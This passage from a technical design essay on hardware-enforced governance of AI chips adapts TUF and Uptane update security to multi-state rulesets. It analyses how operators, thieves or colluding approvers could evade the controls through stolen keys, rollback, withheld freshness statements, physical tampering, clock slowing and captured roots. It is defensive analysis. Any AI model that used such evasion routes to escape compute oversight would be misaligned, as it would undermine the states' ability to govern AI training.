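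| Needed to change | Needed to extend | Refusals that block a change | Refusals that block an extension | Minimum who signed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If an extension needed only one signature, E could extend version 12 alone without contradicting itself, because it never signed version 13. If an extension needs three signatures, at least two approvers have to contradict themselves, and each risks being exposed by the other.

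The overlap gives anyone who sees both documents evidence of double signing, but it doesn't prevent it. The chips therefore accept only extensions that are in the public log, where people can see them. An approver could honestly sign an extension in March and a new ruleset in April, so the approvers also need a definition of a conflict. Each catalogue or extension therefore contains the hash of the one before it, unlike TUF's lists. Two documents conflict if they follow the same predecessor, and an honest approver signs only one of them.

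This rule could leave the approvers deadlocked. Suppose A, B and C sign version 13 because D has promised to join them, and D then backs out. A, B and C can no longer sign an extension without breaking the rule, and D and E are too few to approve one. Each document therefore becomes void if the log hasn't recorded it with enough signatures by a set deadline, and its signers are then free to sign something else.

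An approver caught signing twice could claim that a thief had used its key, and an honest approver might struggle to prove its innocence. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can prove a signature exists by showing it. But proving that a party did not sign something would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key.

### Stolen keys

Suppose an operator obtains the timestamp key at the end of February. It can't write a ruleset, but it can sign fresh statements that point its own chips to an old snapshot. If the office signed that snapshot on 20 February, the snapshot expires on 22 March, so the chips can use version 12 for a week after its withdrawal. If the operator also has two snapshot keys, it can keep the chips on version 12 until that version expires on 1 April.

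A saboteur could instead use the timestamp key for a fast-forward attack. The chips would reject every genuine statement and stop working when the false one expired, unless the approvers had replaced the key by then. If the false statement lasts seven days, the approvers have a week to collect the four signatures this requires. The guarantee processor must also reject statements valid for longer, or a thief could sign one that lasts for years.

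Putting more timestamp keys on the same server wouldn't help because, as Uptane notes, an intruder there could use all of them. The office could instead run three servers in different states and require signatures from two. An intruder would then have to break into two servers, but if two failed for a week, every chip would stop.

The Director's key is less dangerous when each class has only one or two rulesets. If the catalogue had ten rulesets for research sites, an intruder with the key could assign the strictest to a rival's laboratories and the loosest to a friend's.

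A thief with three targets keys can't approve a ruleset. Extensions use separate keys because those three would otherwise be enough to extend version 12. With four targets keys, the thief can sign a ruleset that allows everything, but still has to get it into the log and a snapshot. The office's staff sign snapshots by hand, so they have a chance to ask the teams about an unexpected catalogue. If they miss it, the approvers can use their root keys to replace the stolen keys, then issue a corrected ruleset with a higher release counter, but they can't undo any training that took place in the meantime.

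Losing root keys could be worse than having them copied by a thief. If two approvers lose theirs, the other three can never sign another root file. The current file expires in at most a year, after which the chips can't accept new freshness statements and all of them stop within another week. Each approver therefore needs backup copies, although every extra copy makes theft easier.

### A corrupted build

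An attacker like the one at SolarWinds would do better to target the firmware than the ruleset, which the teams can read. Each team therefore compiles the firmware itself and compares hashes before signing. Any team that reports a mismatch can delay the release by a week while the others investigate.

These checks would not catch a backdoor in the source code itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest a more expensive safeguard for rival blocs, in which each designs and makes its own guarantee processor. Every chip would contain both processors and would lock down if their outputs differed. An attacker would have to corrupt both designs in the same way. But a fault in either processor would stop the chip, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

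### Different rules for chosen sites

A, B, C and D could sign two catalogues, each with its own version 13, and send the harsher one only to E's data centres. At least three of them would have signed both, since 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. The chips accept only logged catalogues, so E would see both and could prove the deception by showing that they share a predecessor. If chips waited three days after a catalogue entered the log before installing it, E would also have time to protest or prepare its data centres.

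The four approvers could harm E without deceiving anyone, by openly signing a single version 13 that cripples a type of chip used mainly in E. E could not block it. The log shows what the approvers have agreed, but only E's vote or its influence outside the system can protect E from an unfair agreement.

The Director's assignments differ between sites by design, so the office logs those too. Otherwise E couldn't find out whether its research sites had stricter rules than everyone else's.

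### An operator who withholds updates

Most car owners want the latest software, and TUF and Uptane depend on somebody acting on a warning that an update has failed. Uptane recommends that an ECU be able to start with a valid image even if its metadata has expired. That is sensible for a car, but a data centre operator who preferred version 12 would ignore the warning and keep running it.

In the chip design, an operator gains nothing by blocking every message starting on 1 March. The chips' last freshness statement, signed on 28 February, expires on 7 March, and the chips stop running. To restart them, the operator has to supply a newer statement along with the snapshot and catalogue it refers to. The chips then receive the 15 March end date for version 12. If they could run without a freshness statement, the operator could keep using version 12 until 1 April, 17 days longer.

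This protection depends on the clock, so an operator who could slow the clock would extend every deadline. Signed replies to random numbers from the chip would avoid this, but they require a two-way connection.

The design must also prevent the operator from replacing the chip's root file or its list of repositories. Uptane lets a carmaker allow third parties to do this.

### Physical attacks

Uptane leaves physical attacks out of scope, but a data centre operator may have thousands of governed chips in one building and months to tamper with them.

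Petrie and Aarne match the enclosure to the kind of attacker. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which deters a state that wants to cheat in secret but not one that no longer cares about being caught. Chips that have to enforce rules therefore need FlexHEG's self-disabling enclosure.

The design needs this enclosure even with signatures and thresholds, because anyone who can rewrite the stored root file, or make the guarantee processor skip a check, can run any rules without stealing an approver's key. Giving each chip its own key for signing reports limits some of the damage, because a thief who extracts the key can fake reports from that chip only.

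Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years. They note that inspectors have used seals for nuclear treaties, but that attackers have reportedly defeated some. A technician could also disguise tampering as repairs.

### Expiry as an off switch

One of The Update Framework's principles is that trust should expire unless somebody renews it. If trust lapses on a door lock, the owner misses an update. A governed chip stops working, so anyone who can prevent the renewal can switch it off:

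- Any three approvers can stop every chip within 90 days by refusing to sign either a new ruleset or an extension.
- Whoever controls the timestamp server can stop every chip in a week by signing nothing.
- Whoever can cut a data centre's connections for a week can stop the chips there.
- Any two approvers can stop every chip in little more than a year by refusing to sign a new root file.

NVIDIA's objection to kill switches therefore applies to this design, even though it contains no shutdown command. The third danger is especially difficult because an attacker needs no keys or political support. A hostile state could cause it by cutting cables, and a severe storm could cause it by accident. The operator could deliver a freshness statement on a USB drive, if the chips accept one that way.

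The approvers also have to decide how abruptly a chip should stop. Uptane raises but doesn't answer a similar question about government commands to cars, which is whether the driver could pull over first or the car would halt wherever it was. A developer can resume a training run from a saved copy, but a hospital may need its diagnostic system at once. Aarne and Petrie suggest it may be possible to separate chips used for AI research from those that run finished models, so that a veto would stop only the research. In this design, chips in the public services class could fall back on a permanent baseline ruleset that prevented training, as long as the approvers accepted that they couldn't force operators to install corrections to it.

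### A captured root

An attacker who captures a carmaker's root keys can control that company's vehicles. In the chip design, a single root governs every chip in five states and in any others that join, so an attacker with four root keys can rewrite the rules for all of those chips.

Four governments acting together have the same power as someone who steals four signing keys. A chip can't distinguish four signatures produced by a fair decision from four produced by conspiracy or theft.

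Uptane recommends updating cars at a dealer after a serious key theft, because without trusted hardware it is difficult to be sure that a remote repair has worked. For chips, technicians would have to visit the data centres, and the approvers would have to agree whose technicians could enter which buildings at a time when they might be accusing each other of the theft. The enclosure makes the repair harder still, because any method that technicians can use to replace a chip's root file also gives attackers a way to replace it.

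Splitting the root would make capture less likely. Uptane's deployment guide describes rental, military and other fleets whose managers want a say in updates. Their vehicles can require signatures from three repositories: the carmaker's catalogue, the carmaker's Director and the fleet's own Director. Two blocs of states could similarly keep separate roots and catalogues, and their chips would accept only rulesets listed in both. No chip would then accept rules from an attacker who had captured only one root. But the guide warns that a fleet can't install any update until both sides agree, and chips whose rules expire would stop working if the blocs failed to agree in time.

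### Sites without an internet connection

Some data centres may keep their chips off the internet to protect their AI models, but Uptane normally requires two-way communication between a device and its Director. *Offline Updates* (Oster and Wise, 2021) sets out an approved extension for devices that can't do this, such as industrial machines on isolated networks. The Director gains a role that signs lists of images for offline installation. Somebody copies a signed list onto a USB drive, along with the images, the catalogue and every root file since the first. The device then checks that the Director's list matches the catalogue, as it would online. Toradex offers a version of this called a Lockbox.

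To keep old drives from becoming a permanent way to roll devices back, the offline lists have a separate snapshot with its own version number and expiry date. A device that has already received snapshot 21 will accept a drive carrying snapshot 18 only if the list on it is still current. Devices that sometimes go online download the latest offline snapshot when they connect. A device that never goes online can detect an outdated list only with information from another drive.

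Oster and Wise recommend that most devices skip the expiry check on the catalogue's snapshot, which often expires too soon for offline use. The risk is acceptable because a factory owner has no reason to choose an old drive on purpose. An operator of governed chips might have a reason to, so those chips have to keep the check.

Isolated sites also need freshness statements. If each statement were valid for seven days, couriers would have to make at least 52 deliveries a year. Thirty-day statements would reduce that to about 12 deliveries, but an operator who received one on 28 February could go on using version 12 until 30 March, 15 days after its withdrawal. A data diode could avoid this trade-off by bringing in statements daily, but the chips' reports would still have to leave by courier.

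The offline lists also apply to a type of device rather than to an individual device, so a technician can use the same drive on many machines. For chip rules, each list would have to name a class of site. Otherwise a research laboratory could borrow a drive from a site with looser rules.

### Per-site rules, short expiry and high thresholds

Per-site rules are useful because data centres do different work. A ruleset strict enough for the largest training runs might burden a hospital with pointless checks, and one that suited the hospital might allow dangerous research. The Director also needs to assign different rulesets during a trial. But the same power can be used to discriminate between sites, and each extra ruleset needs testing. With four chip models and three firmware versions, one ruleset requires testing 12 combinations, and six rulesets require testing 72. A few classes defined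 in the catalogue would provide most of the benefit while leaving the Director little room to favour particular sites.

Short expiry times help when AI developers find loopholes quickly, but they leave less time to recover from an outage and may wear out the chip's memory. Uptane calculates that memory that survives 10,000 writes would last about 27 years if an ECU updated its stored time once a day. If a chip wrote to the same place every ten minutes, the interval Dalrymple suggested for FlexHEG, the memory would last about 69 days.

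Shortening the lifetime of freshness statements is safer than shortening the lifetime of rulesets. A server renews the statements automatically, and engineers can repair the server if it fails. Renewing a ruleset requires states to agree, so if rulesets expired after 30 days, three reluctant approvers could threaten a shutdown every month.

A high threshold ensures that rules reflect broad agreement and forces a thief, or a government that coerces signers, to obtain more keys. It also helps anyone who benefits from a flaw in the current rules. If D and E were splitting training runs across sites, they could keep that loophole open by refusing to sign version 13. The other three would then have to choose between extending the flawed rules and letting every chip stop. With a five-of-five threshold, E could do this alone.

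If the approvers tried to solve this by letting three of them sign urgent security fixes, those three could also change how any rule works without a fourth approver. A chip can't distinguish a fix from a new rule, and firmware controls how every rule works.
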